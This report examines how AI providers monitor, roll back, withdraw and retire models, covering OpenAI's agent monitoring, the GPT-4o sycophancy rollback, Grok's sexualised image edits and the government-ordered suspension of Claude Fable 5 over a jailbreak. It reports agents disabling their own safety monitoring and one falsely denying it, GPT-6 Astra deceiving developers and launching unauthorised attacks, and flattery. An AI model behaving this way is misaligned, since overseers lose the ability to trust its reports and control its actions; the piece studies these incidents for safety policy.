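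OpenAI's monitors now page staff when an agent does something dangerous. The most promising change is that, for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, responders let the test run because they saw no need to stop it, whereas under the new rule they would need a reason to let it continue.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff then have 30 minutes to decide. If these limits had applied to the 12:03 alert on July 19, staff could have paused the tests by about 13:03, before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43.

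OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company improved those monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they should do well on it. Their performance on a different kind of misbehaviour is much less certain, and an alert helps only if somebody acts on it.

In October, METR reported gaps in the system that OpenAI had used to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) says the company now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

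Agents have already caused problems for the new system. On October 20 OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI thought the agents might simply have been too persistent, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. Monitoring that an agent can weaken needs a separate safeguard, such as limits on what the agent can access.

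OpenAI is adding these and stronger barriers between test environments and the internet. It is also building a tool that lets responders stop every test of a given type at once, and clarifying who may pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart. Several of these measures were still in development in August.

### California's lawsuit and the federal inquiry

California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The state's incident-reporting law probably didn't apply to the attack, because nobody was hurt.

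The warnings of May, June and July are the most obvious evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack, and the company's admission that they "should have" prompted an earlier response won't help its defence. In August, however, OpenAI had described a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" in which the agents used security flaws that nobody had known about. OpenAI may have been unable to predict which flaws its agents would use and still have had enough reason by June 27 to stop the test.

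The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, opened its own inquiry in the summer. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

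Anthropic said the FTC's inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The FTC is relying on its power over unfair or deceptive business practices. That power fits a company's claims about its safeguards fairly well, but fits the harm to the victims less well, because neither Hugging Face nor the Philadelphia police was harmed as a buyer of an AI product.

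## When is a model rolled back or taken offline at once?

When their agents misbehaved in tests, OpenAI and Anthropic could stop the tests without affecting many customers. Correcting a model that the public already uses is harder because each correction takes something away from people who rely on the model. The provider can fix the model in place, roll it back or take it offline. Providers made different choices in the best-known cases of 2025 and 2026, and in one case the US government forced the choice.

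### How OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained the likely cause. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The update also included several other changes, and each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

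OpenAI had tested the update before release. The results of its automated tests were generally good, but none measured flattery, and its safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company relied on the trial results and launched it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

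The trial was almost certain to miss the problem because it measured whether people liked the model, and a flattering model does well on that measure. A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. The expert testers were the only check that didn't depend on users' approval.

For two days after the launch, OpenAI watched how people used the new version, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. This quickly removed much of the harm. They began the full rollback on Monday and took about 24 hours to complete it, to avoid introducing new faults. Users had the faulty version for about four days after it had reached everyone.

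A rollback suited this fault well because the update had caused it, the previous version was still available, and hundreds of millions of people had already used that version. Nobody lost access to ChatGPT during the change. The quick fix to the instructions reduced the harm while the slower correction was under way.

OpenAI then changed how it approves releases. It promised that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a launch even if the measurements looked good. It said it would test for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce even small updates and describe their known limitations. It had not announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle. If the first promise had been in force in April, the testers' unease might have stopped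 the launch, though OpenAI's managers would still have had to decide whether that unease was serious enough to do so.

### Why the limits on Grok left gaps

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is built into his social network X. In early January 2026, people were using it to undress women and children in photographs. At the peak, they did this thousands of times an hour in Grok's public replies, according to Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026).

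X first blamed its users. On January 3, after nearly a week of complaints, it warned that people who prompted Grok to make illegal images could lose their accounts and face legal consequences. It announced no changes to Grok, as Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reported. Bans make sense when a few people get around a model's safeguards, but they work badly when the model makes such images for anyone who asks, because each banned user has already made the images and thousands of others can make more.

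The company first limited image generation and editing the following week, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). On January 14 it announced stricter limits. The Grok account on X would no longer edit photos to show real people in revealing clothing for any user. The company also restricted generating such images, but only in places where they are illegal, according to the German broadcaster DW. Only paying subscribers could use the account's image tools, which xAI said would make it easier to hold abusers accountable.

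When the Associated Press checked the next morning, free users could still edit images with a button on X, and on Grok's website and app, according to *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026). A user with a free account in California could still generate images of people in bikinis.

Nine Reuters reporters then uploaded photos of themselves in ordinary clothes and asked Grok to undress them or put them in provocative poses. Between January 14 and 16, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua. In 17 cases, the reporters had told Grok they would use the image to humiliate the person.

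These tests were small, and some may have taken place before the new limits fully took effect. But in February, Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) found that Grok was still making such images. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reported that the public Grok account no longer produced as many, so the limits reduced the most visible abuse.

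xAI had restricted one route to the model and left others open. It could instead have turned off all editing of photos of people, on every route, until it had a filter that worked. Some users would have lost a harmless tool for a few weeks, but it is hard to think of anyone who would have been seriously hurt. The victims can't undo the publication of an image, so the delay was much more costly for them.

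### The order that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on the same day. Both use the same underlying model, which is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software.

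| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. Eastern | The US government orders Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals; Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| June 26 | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide on its own platforms; cloud companies follow soon after |

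The Commerce Department issued the order, a US official confirmed to Bloomberg (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The order relied on export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive goods and technology to other countries. They can also apply inside the United States, where giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as a "deemed export". The order therefore covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those employed by Anthropic.

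The requirement took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A billing address doesn't show citizenship, and an API request may come from software that serves people of many nationalities. Anthropic decided it could be sure of complying only by cutting off everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for affected companies by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the suspension as the first known case of the US using export controls against a particular frontier model. The firm advised customers to look for software that automatically switches to Anthropic's newest model, because a company might depend on Fable 5 without having chosen it. It also warned that moving to another model could require new checks, such as how that model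 handles data.

The government's letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials told the company that they had learned of a jailbreak. The administration's public explanation was that hostile actors might use one to get past the model's safeguards. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites Politico's report that officials had also asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, and that he had resisted.

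When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. He didn't say what the government had found wrong with it.

The order also matched the stated danger poorly. It did not restrict Americans, so an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak if Anthropic had been able to separate users by nationality. And it covered Mythos 5, which vetted defenders were using to find flaws before attackers did. Over 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5 after two weeks, while foreign partners waited longer.

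### What Amazon's researchers found

Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude, found the jailbreak, a way to prompt Fable 5 so that it identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. In its first statement, Anthropic mentioned only the vulnerabilities, which it called minor and already known, and compared the method to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. It described the exploit on June 30 in a fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

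Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration. It lists eight, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. If these results are right, the US government had barred foreigners from using an American model because of something a Chinese model could already do.

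Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government hasn't published evidence against it. Even if the comparison is accurate, it covers only what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5, and the same prompting method might have produced something more dangerous on a harder target. Anthropic says the method was narrow and didn't reach the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart, but outsiders can't check this without the Amazon report.

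Anthropic's explanation is plausible given how Fable 5's classifiers work. They deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, because some dangerous requests look similar. Anthropic calls this extra blocking a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak gets answers to requests within this margin, and those answers are rarely dangerous. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic considers the Amazon finding a minor jailbreak. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak and did not find one.

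Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 69 times would still have an even chance of at least one success. But someone who keeps trying is likely to be noticed, and Anthropic says the answers that do get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

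The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. When this happens, the user sees a notice and the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Within days of Fable 5's return, users complained that it restricted more coding tasks and refused basic questions in biology, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic promised to reduce the false alarms but published no rate for them, so it isn't possible to say how much useful work is disrupted for each attack blocked.

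### Critics of the government and of Anthropic

The software developer Willison (2026) responded to the order by writing, "Well this is nuts". *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports two other reactions. Dean Ball, a policy expert who had briefly worked in the Trump administration, called the order "cartoonish" and couldn't tell whether officials wanted to punish Anthropic or were extreme hawks on national security. He also found it inconsistent that the same administration wanted to sell advanced AI chips to China but wouldn't let the British use an American model. Gary Marcus, who often criticises AI companies, thought the order would persuade Chinese-born researchers to leave American laboratories and make investors doubt American AI firms.

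The government lifted the controls after 18 days, once Anthropic had blocked the technique. That fits a real security worry better than a plan to damage the company, though the suspicion of punishment is understandable given the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic earlier in the year. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks and computing power for joint research. Officials may have wanted those commitments as much as the new classifier.

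Anthropic's main objection was that every model on the market has narrow jailbreaks, so a government that withdrew models for this reason would have to withdraw all of them. That argument is sound but incomplete. Fable 5 was built on a more dangerous model than its competitors, so officials could reasonably worry more about a jailbreak in Fable 5 than about the same jailbreak in another model.

Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, blamed Anthropic for the government's order. The company had announced that Mythos was too dangerous to release widely and had then advertised the safeguards that made Fable 5 safe. He argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon shouldn't be surprised when the government regulates it as one. This helps to explain the order but doesn't justify it. Companies should be able to describe the dangers of their models honestly, and if doing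 so makes a shutdown more likely, they will say less. Girnus himself noted that earlier attempts to control software exports, such as those of encryption in the 1990s, had generally failed.

### Scoring a jailbreak

Part of the trouble in June was that nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since started work on one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The version it proposed on June 30 has four criteria, all of them about hacking:

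- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes the user beyond tools that are already widely available, including weaker models
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack the same technique works for
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little skill and effort someone needs to turn it into an attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone else could find or obtain the technique

Anthropic described low and high scores on each criterion but gave no scale and no way to combine the scores. The scores below use an invented scale from 0 to 3. The second jailbreak is also an invented example, in which a criminal group has found a prompt that makes a model plan and carry out complete attacks on companies' networks, and no other available tool can do this.

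| Criterion | Amazon's finding | Invented jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: at least eight other models wrote the same exploit | 3: even experts could not do this as fast |
| Breadth | 1: finding flaws in code, and one exploit | 3: works against banks, hospitals and power companies |
| Ease of weaponization | 2: a simple request, but someone would still have to build an attack | 3: works on the first or second try |
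| Discoverability | 2: close to an ordinary coding request, but not public | 1: only one group knows it |
| Total | 5 | 10 |

The first score relies on Anthropic's own tests, so anyone who distrusts those tests would raise the score. The third and fourth scores are rough because Anthropic hasn't said how many attempts Amazon's researchers needed.

Adding up the scores is misleading. Amazon's finding gave attackers nothing new, yet it gets half the total of a jailbreak that could shut down hospitals. It scores points for being easy, which hardly matters if the result is useless. Multiplying the scores would fix this but create a worse problem, because a devastating technique that only one group could find might score 0 for discoverability and therefore 0 overall.

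A provider would do better to look at capability gain first. If it is close to zero, the provider can repair the classifier at its normal pace. If it is high, the provider can use the other three scores to judge how many hours it has to respond. In the hypothetical case, the low discoverability score is not very reassuring, because the only group that knows the technique is one that should not have it.

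For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it has confirmed how serious they are. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. A provider should act long before that point. Anthropic doesn't say whether these mitigations could include taking the model offline, which the government had just made it do. It has set up a team to watch for reports of jailbreaks at all hours and invites outside researchers to submit them.

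These criteria wouldn't have helped with GPT-4o or Grok. Nobody had to trick GPT-4o into flattery, and Grok undressed people on request.

### Who can order a withdrawal

A provider can withdraw its own model at any time, subject to its contracts. Governments have several legal ways to force a withdrawal, most of which apply in only part of the world.

| Who | Legal basis | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
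| US Commerce Department | Export controls | Stop access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the country |
| European Commission | AI Act | Require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model in the EU |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Order temporary measures on very large platforms in urgent cases, and fine them |
| National governments and regulators | Local law | Block a service in their own country, sometimes through a court |

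Article 93 of the AI Act gives the Commission its power over general-purpose models. The Commission can first demand documents and test the model. If the tests raise a serious and well-founded concern about systemic risk, it can ask the provider to reduce that risk. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model where that is necessary and appropriate. These are formally "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one, up to the same limit as for an unreported incident. The Commission may discuss the problem with the provider beforehand and can make the provider's proposals binding.

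This procedure is much closer to what Anthropic asked for in June, a transparent legal process based on technical facts, but it is also likely to be slower. The Commission could not have used it against Fable 5, since it could not enforce these rules until August.

European authorities investigated Grok under other laws. The European Commission opened an investigation on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, which requires X to assess and reduce the risks of its services (Bellissens, 2026). Britain's regulator, Ofcom (2026), had begun an investigation two weeks earlier. It welcomed the new limits but kept the case open to find out what had gone wrong.

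Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok completely without waiting for an investigation. The blocks only partly protected people, since a user abroad could still create a fake nude from a photo of someone in Jakarta. But they put pressure on xAI within days, and X announced stricter limits soon afterwards. California had opened an investigation the same day, so it is impossible to say which government's action mattered most.

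The American order had the widest effect, although its legal basis was among the least suitable. Export law is meant to keep technology from foreigners and has no test for whether a chatbot is safe for the public. Under it, Anthropic had no chance to respond before losing its newest product.

### The model OpenAI never released

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, so it did not have to consider withdrawing it after release. On September 28, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had shown high levels of deception and a tendency to go beyond users' requests without checking with them, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

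In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the Associated Press called this a delay, while other outlets wrote that OpenAI had scrapped the model. Both descriptions are partly right, because OpenAI gave up on this version but planned to build later versions of GPT-6 from the same base model.

OpenAI had promised to make this kind of decision after the GPT-4o rollback, when it said that deception could block a launch. Holding the new model back was also far less disruptive than a withdrawal, since no product depended on it yet. But OpenAI lost a launch just before its annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic.

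On the same day, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, the version already on the market, had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It had invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. OpenAI kept it available. The model often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, which makes the result less alarming, but it also attacked targets that its reasoning described as real. OpenAI may have judged that GPT-6.1 was clearly worse. But a company will naturally need stronger evidence to withdraw a popular model than to postpone a new one, even if the two are about equally dangerous.

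Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, argues that OpenAI made the right decision but that no company should make it alone. Competitors can profit from one firm's caution, and the firm always has a financial incentive to release. Jackson wants governments to test models and decide whether they are safe enough. The June order shows how that can go wrong if a government has the power to stop a model but no published standard for using it. *Fable's Return and Fallout* doubts that governments should intervene at all but agrees that, if they do, companies need to know the rules beforehand. DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board.

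Holding back a release also protects only the public, and only from customers' use of that model. OpenAI could still run GPT-6.1 Astra internally, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had come mostly from a model OpenAI never meant to release. The company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, which addresses the danger from unreleased models more directly.

### Choosing between a fix, a rollback and a shutdown

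All the faulty models in these cases needed some kind of repair. The provider's main decision is whether users get the faulty model, an older one, part of the model, or nothing while it works on the repair.

Severe or irreversible harm calls for the quickest measure available, even a crude one that the provider refines later. OpenAI did this on a small scale when it changed GPT-4o's instructions on the Sunday night. xAI was slower, taking about two weeks to move from threats against users to a partial limit.

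The provider then needs to know whether it has a safe model to fall back on. OpenAI could return to an earlier version of GPT-4o. Fable 5 was three days old and had no earlier version, but Opus 4.8 could do much of the same work, and Anthropic now uses it as a fallback for blocked requests.

A shutdown also does little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider needs ten days to fix a jailbreak, and each day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that would cost $5 billion. The expected loss is then $5 million a day. Taking the model offline prevents all such attacks through this model but costs customers $2 million a day. Refusing every request about cybersecurity costs only $200,000 a day but stops half the attacks.

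| Could attackers use other models instead? | Take the model offline | Refuse cybersecurity requests |
|---|---|---|
| No | Prevents $50 million, costs $20 million: gain of $30 million | Prevents $25 million, costs $2 million: gain of $23 million |
| Yes, for 9 attacks in 10 | Prevents $5 million, costs $20 million: loss of $15 million | Prevents $2.5 million, costs $2 million: gain of $0.5 million |

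The jailbreak is equally dangerous in both rows, but shutting the model down is the best choice in the first row and the worst in the second. In a real case, nobody knows the daily chance of an attack, and a provider may accept greater expected losses to avoid a disaster it could never repair. But the calculation shows why Anthropic and the government argued about what weaker models could do.

Providers take a risk if they keep a model online because other models can do the same things. If each provider compares its model only with those already on the market, all of them can release slightly more dangerous models in turn, and none will seem to have added much danger. It also matters how easily people can get the same capability elsewhere. Software for making fake nude images of real people existed before Grok, but Grok brought it to a mainstream social network and posted the results publicly.

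Providers should be readiest to withdraw a model soon after release, when they know least about it and a shutdown disrupts fewer products than it would a year later.

By these standards, the public evidence doesn't support taking Fable 5 offline. The known jailbreak seems to have given attackers almost nothing, and Anthropic could have sent all cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 while it trained the new classifier. The government may have had other evidence that would change this conclusion, but it could have shown that evidence to an independent evaluator without making it public.

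## When should a model be retired for good?

Most planned retirements happen for operational reasons, not because of a jailbreak or an accident. Anthropic retires models "to ensure capacity for new model releases". Even a model that hardly anyone uses occupies servers, because the provider has to keep its weights loaded to serve requests. OpenAI cited declining use for a group of retirements in September 2025. In April 2026, the reasons it gave were to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model.

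Both companies describe their newer models as safer, but neither schedule gives danger as the reason for retiring a particular model. By contrast, a voluntary risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute, tells developers to stop deploying a system when severe harm is imminent or already happening, or when the system poses a catastrophic risk, "until risks can be sufficiently managed". This is a suspension, and it becomes a retirement only if nobody can reduce the risk enough. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts the framework for developers of the largest models and asks them to decide beforehand how much risk is too much.

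Under the framework, someone should also be responsible for a way to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that doesn't perform as intended. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) adds loss of support, for example when a supplier ends a contract or nobody can maintain the system. Together, these sources suggest retiring a model if its risk stays above the limit, if it has a fault that nobody can repair, if nobody maintains it, or if a safer model can do the same work.

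A provider that thinks mainly about capacity can wrongly keep a risky model because it is popular, or retire a reliable one because only a few hospitals use it.

### How much notice customers get

A Claude model starts as active, may become legacy, and is then deprecated and finally retired. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and it emails customers who are using the model through its API. For most active models, it also gives the earliest date it might retire them, usually a year after release.

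The table compares the notice that customers got in ten cases, counted from the providers' published dates.

| Model | Announced | Access ends | Days of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | January 21, 2025 | July 21, 2025 | 181 |
| Claude Opus 3 | June 30, 2025 | January 5, 2026 | 189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 30, 2026 | November 30, 2026 | 61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 23, 2026 | January 22, 2027 | 60 |
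| GPT-5 | June 11, 2026 | December 11, 2026 | 183 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 18, 2026 | June 1, 2026 | 103 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | November 2, 2026 | December 1, 2026 | 29 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 1, 2026 | December 15, 2026 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | October 8, 2026 | October 8, 2026 | 0 |

In 2025 Anthropic sometimes gave three times its minimum notice before retiring a model. Since December of that year, every model with a fixed retirement date has had 60 to 62 days' notice.

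OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews. It reserves the right to move faster for safety or legal compliance. GPT-5 got the full six months, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got about three, and OpenAI's schedule gives no reason for the difference. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complains that the company is shutting these models down "without required notice".

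Even six months' notice can be less useful than it sounds. In August, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5. By November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol, so customers who had promptly tested GPT-5.6 Sol might have to start again. Customers also lose their fine-tuned versions of a model when OpenAI shuts down the underlying model.

Google gives the least notice for some of its newest models. Eight weeks after releasing Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, Google announced in a single note that it had deprecated the model and was sending all its requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google will do the same to Gemini 4 Argon on December 15, nine weeks after its release, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

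Unlike an ordinary retirement, this rerouting keeps the old name working but sends requests to a different model. For a chatbot that suggests recipes, that is probably better than an error message. It is worse for carefully tested software, which keeps running, so the change may go unnoticed. Google says Argon and its replacement accept the same kinds of request at the same price, but warns that the replacement can take longer and use more paid output on hard tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and its replacement differ more, and some software written for the old model has to change.

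A provider can also restrict access to a model before retiring it. On September 18 Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, to preserve capacity, and stressed that it had not deprecated them. It deprecated two of them 45 days later. The developer c-endo had run into such a limit, described in *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"*, while the published shutdown date was still months away. A business that plans to open a second account as a backup could find that the old model isn't available there.

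### Why the date depends on the seller

Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the versions of Claude they operate. They decide how long to run a model on their hardware, and they have their own customers to consider.

People who used GPT-4o had at least three deadlines. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026 but left the API unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). Standard deployments on Microsoft's cloud would keep working until March 31, according to an answer to Patel (2026) on Microsoft's support forum. Developers who buy directly from OpenAI have until January 2027.

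Retirement dates can differ between services at the same company. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer asked why one Google service listed no shutdown date for the model while another listed October 20, 2026. On November 16, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed Gemini 3.7 Flash as a supported model, more than five weeks after Google began rerouting requests on its other service.

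Where the seller hosts the replacement models matters too. The developer of a family wellness app wrote in *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1* that its Canadian data had to stay in Canada, but the recommended replacements ran only in the United States, in the EU or on Google's global network. The date of the change was October 20 in Google's email and October 16 in its documentation. Google Cloud began offering Gemini 3.8 Flash in Canada on November 9. The old model may have stayed available until then under an extended-access scheme, but the developer had no confirmation of that when it asked.

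### Does an old model become more dangerous?

A model's weights don't change with age, so any new danger comes from the people and software around it. People keep finding and sharing jailbreaks, and Anthropic stops updating a model after labeling it "legacy". Developers also build better tools, so a model that could only write text when its provider tested it may later run inside software that lets it search the web, execute code and correct its own mistakes. The original safety tests then understate what someone can do with it.

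These arguments are plausible, but providers can address both problems. The classifiers used as filters are separate from the model, so a provider can keep improving them for an old model. Anthropic stops updating models it labels "legacy", but its definition of the term doesn't specify whether this includes updates to filters.

Attackers can also usually get a more capable model. If newer models, including downloadable ones, can do more than the old one, an attacker gains less each year by breaking into the old one. Anthropic made the same comparison with other available tools for Fable 5. This reasoning fails if every new model refuses a request that the old one still answers, because the worst-guarded model is then the most useful to an attacker, even if it is not the most capable.

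An old model can pose risks even if nobody attacks it. Medical advice changes, for example, so a model trained three years ago may confidently recommend a treatment that doctors have since abandoned.

A newer model isn't automatically safer, as GPT-6 Astra's higher rate of unauthorised attacks in simulations showed. To decide whether to retire an old model, a provider could repeat its release tests every few months with the latest jailbreaks and tools. It would have a safety reason to retire the model if the results got worse, and only a commercial reason otherwise.

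The replacement can also do worse on a task that nobody has tested it on. Retell AI, whose customers build AI agents on other companies' models, moved those customers off Gemini 2.5 Flash on May 2, 2026 so that a shutdown on June 17 wouldn't interrupt their service. One customer, aamran, reported in *Why gemini 2.5 flash is removed?* that the agent no longer worked as it should with instructions written for the old model. But Google's *Gemini deprecations* had listed June 2026 only as the earliest possible shutdown date, and Google kept the model running until December 1, seven months after Retell moved its customers.

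Another developer reported in *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* that a newer Gemini model made things up 90% of the time on a simple task that an older one had handled reliably. These are individual users' complaints, and people whose migration went smoothly rarely post about it. Still, the complaints show why good results on general benchmarks can't replace a test on the customer's own task.

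### A hospital's 60 days

Suppose a hospital uses a triage tool that reads what patients write when they arrive at the emergency department and suggests how urgently each one needs a doctor. A nurse makes the final decision. On March 1, 2027, the provider announces that it will retire the tool's model in 60 days, on April 30.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provider emails the hospital, but the message goes to an engineer who has left |
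| 8 | A colleague sees the date on the provider's website |
| 10 | A usage report reveals that the software for discharge letters relies on the same model |
| 11–25 | Staff test the replacement on past patients |
| 26–40 | Both models assess new patients, but nurses see only the old model's suggestions |
| 41 | The hospital's safety committee approves the change |
| 43 | The hospital switches on a Tuesday morning, when most senior staff are on duty |
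| 43–60 | The old model remains available as a fallback |
| 60 | The provider retires the old model |

The testers use the records of 3,000 past patients, of whom 300 turned out to be emergencies. The replacement gives the right level of urgency for 94% of all patients, compared with 91% for the old model. But it underrates 15 of the 300 emergencies, while the old model underrated only 6. If the testers had measured only overall accuracy, they would have missed that the replacement is worse for the patients who most need urgent care.

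The testers notice that the new model treats very short messages as mild complaints. After they rewrite its instructions, it underrates only 5 of the 300. But they wrote those instructions after studying these same patients, so the improvement may not carry over to others. On 300 different emergencies, it underrates 7. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 5%, so the test doesn't prove that the new model is as safe as the old one. The hospital therefore runs both models side by side for 15 days, and doctors review every patient the models rate differently.

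For 17 days after the switch, the hospital can return to the old model if something goes wrong. From day 60, the only fallback is a printed triage chart. Many nurses have never used the chart, so each shift practises with it before the old model is retired.

Sixty days is enough here only because nothing else went wrong. If the safety committee had asked for another month of tests, the hospital should have turned the tool off on April 30 and used the chart rather than rely on a model it hadn't finished checking. A regulator that treats the tool as a medical device might also need to approve the change, which could easily take longer than two months.

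With 14 days' notice, the deadline would have come during the first tests. If the provider had then rerouted requests, the tool would have kept making suggestions from an unapproved model. If the provider identifies the model that produced each answer, the hospital could guard against this by having its software check the name and stop if it changes.

### What remains after the shutdown

The hospital still has work to do once the old model is gone. Frimpong calls the effects that outlast a system "AI debris" and sorts them into six kinds. Patients' records may still contain the tool's old scores (data debris), and forms or routines may still rely on having a score (procedural debris). Nurses may be out of practice at triage (capability debris). A patient whom the tool underrated may still be waiting for compensation (equity debris), with nobody clearly responsible for providing it (accountability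 debris). The public may distrust the hospital's next system (legitimacy debris).

Frimpong gives the example of a hiring tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017. The tool marked down applications containing the word "women's", and Amazon abandoned it when it couldn't reliably remove the bias. Recruiters had seen the tool's recommendations and may have picked up some of its bias, but Frimpong acknowledges that no public evidence shows whether they did.

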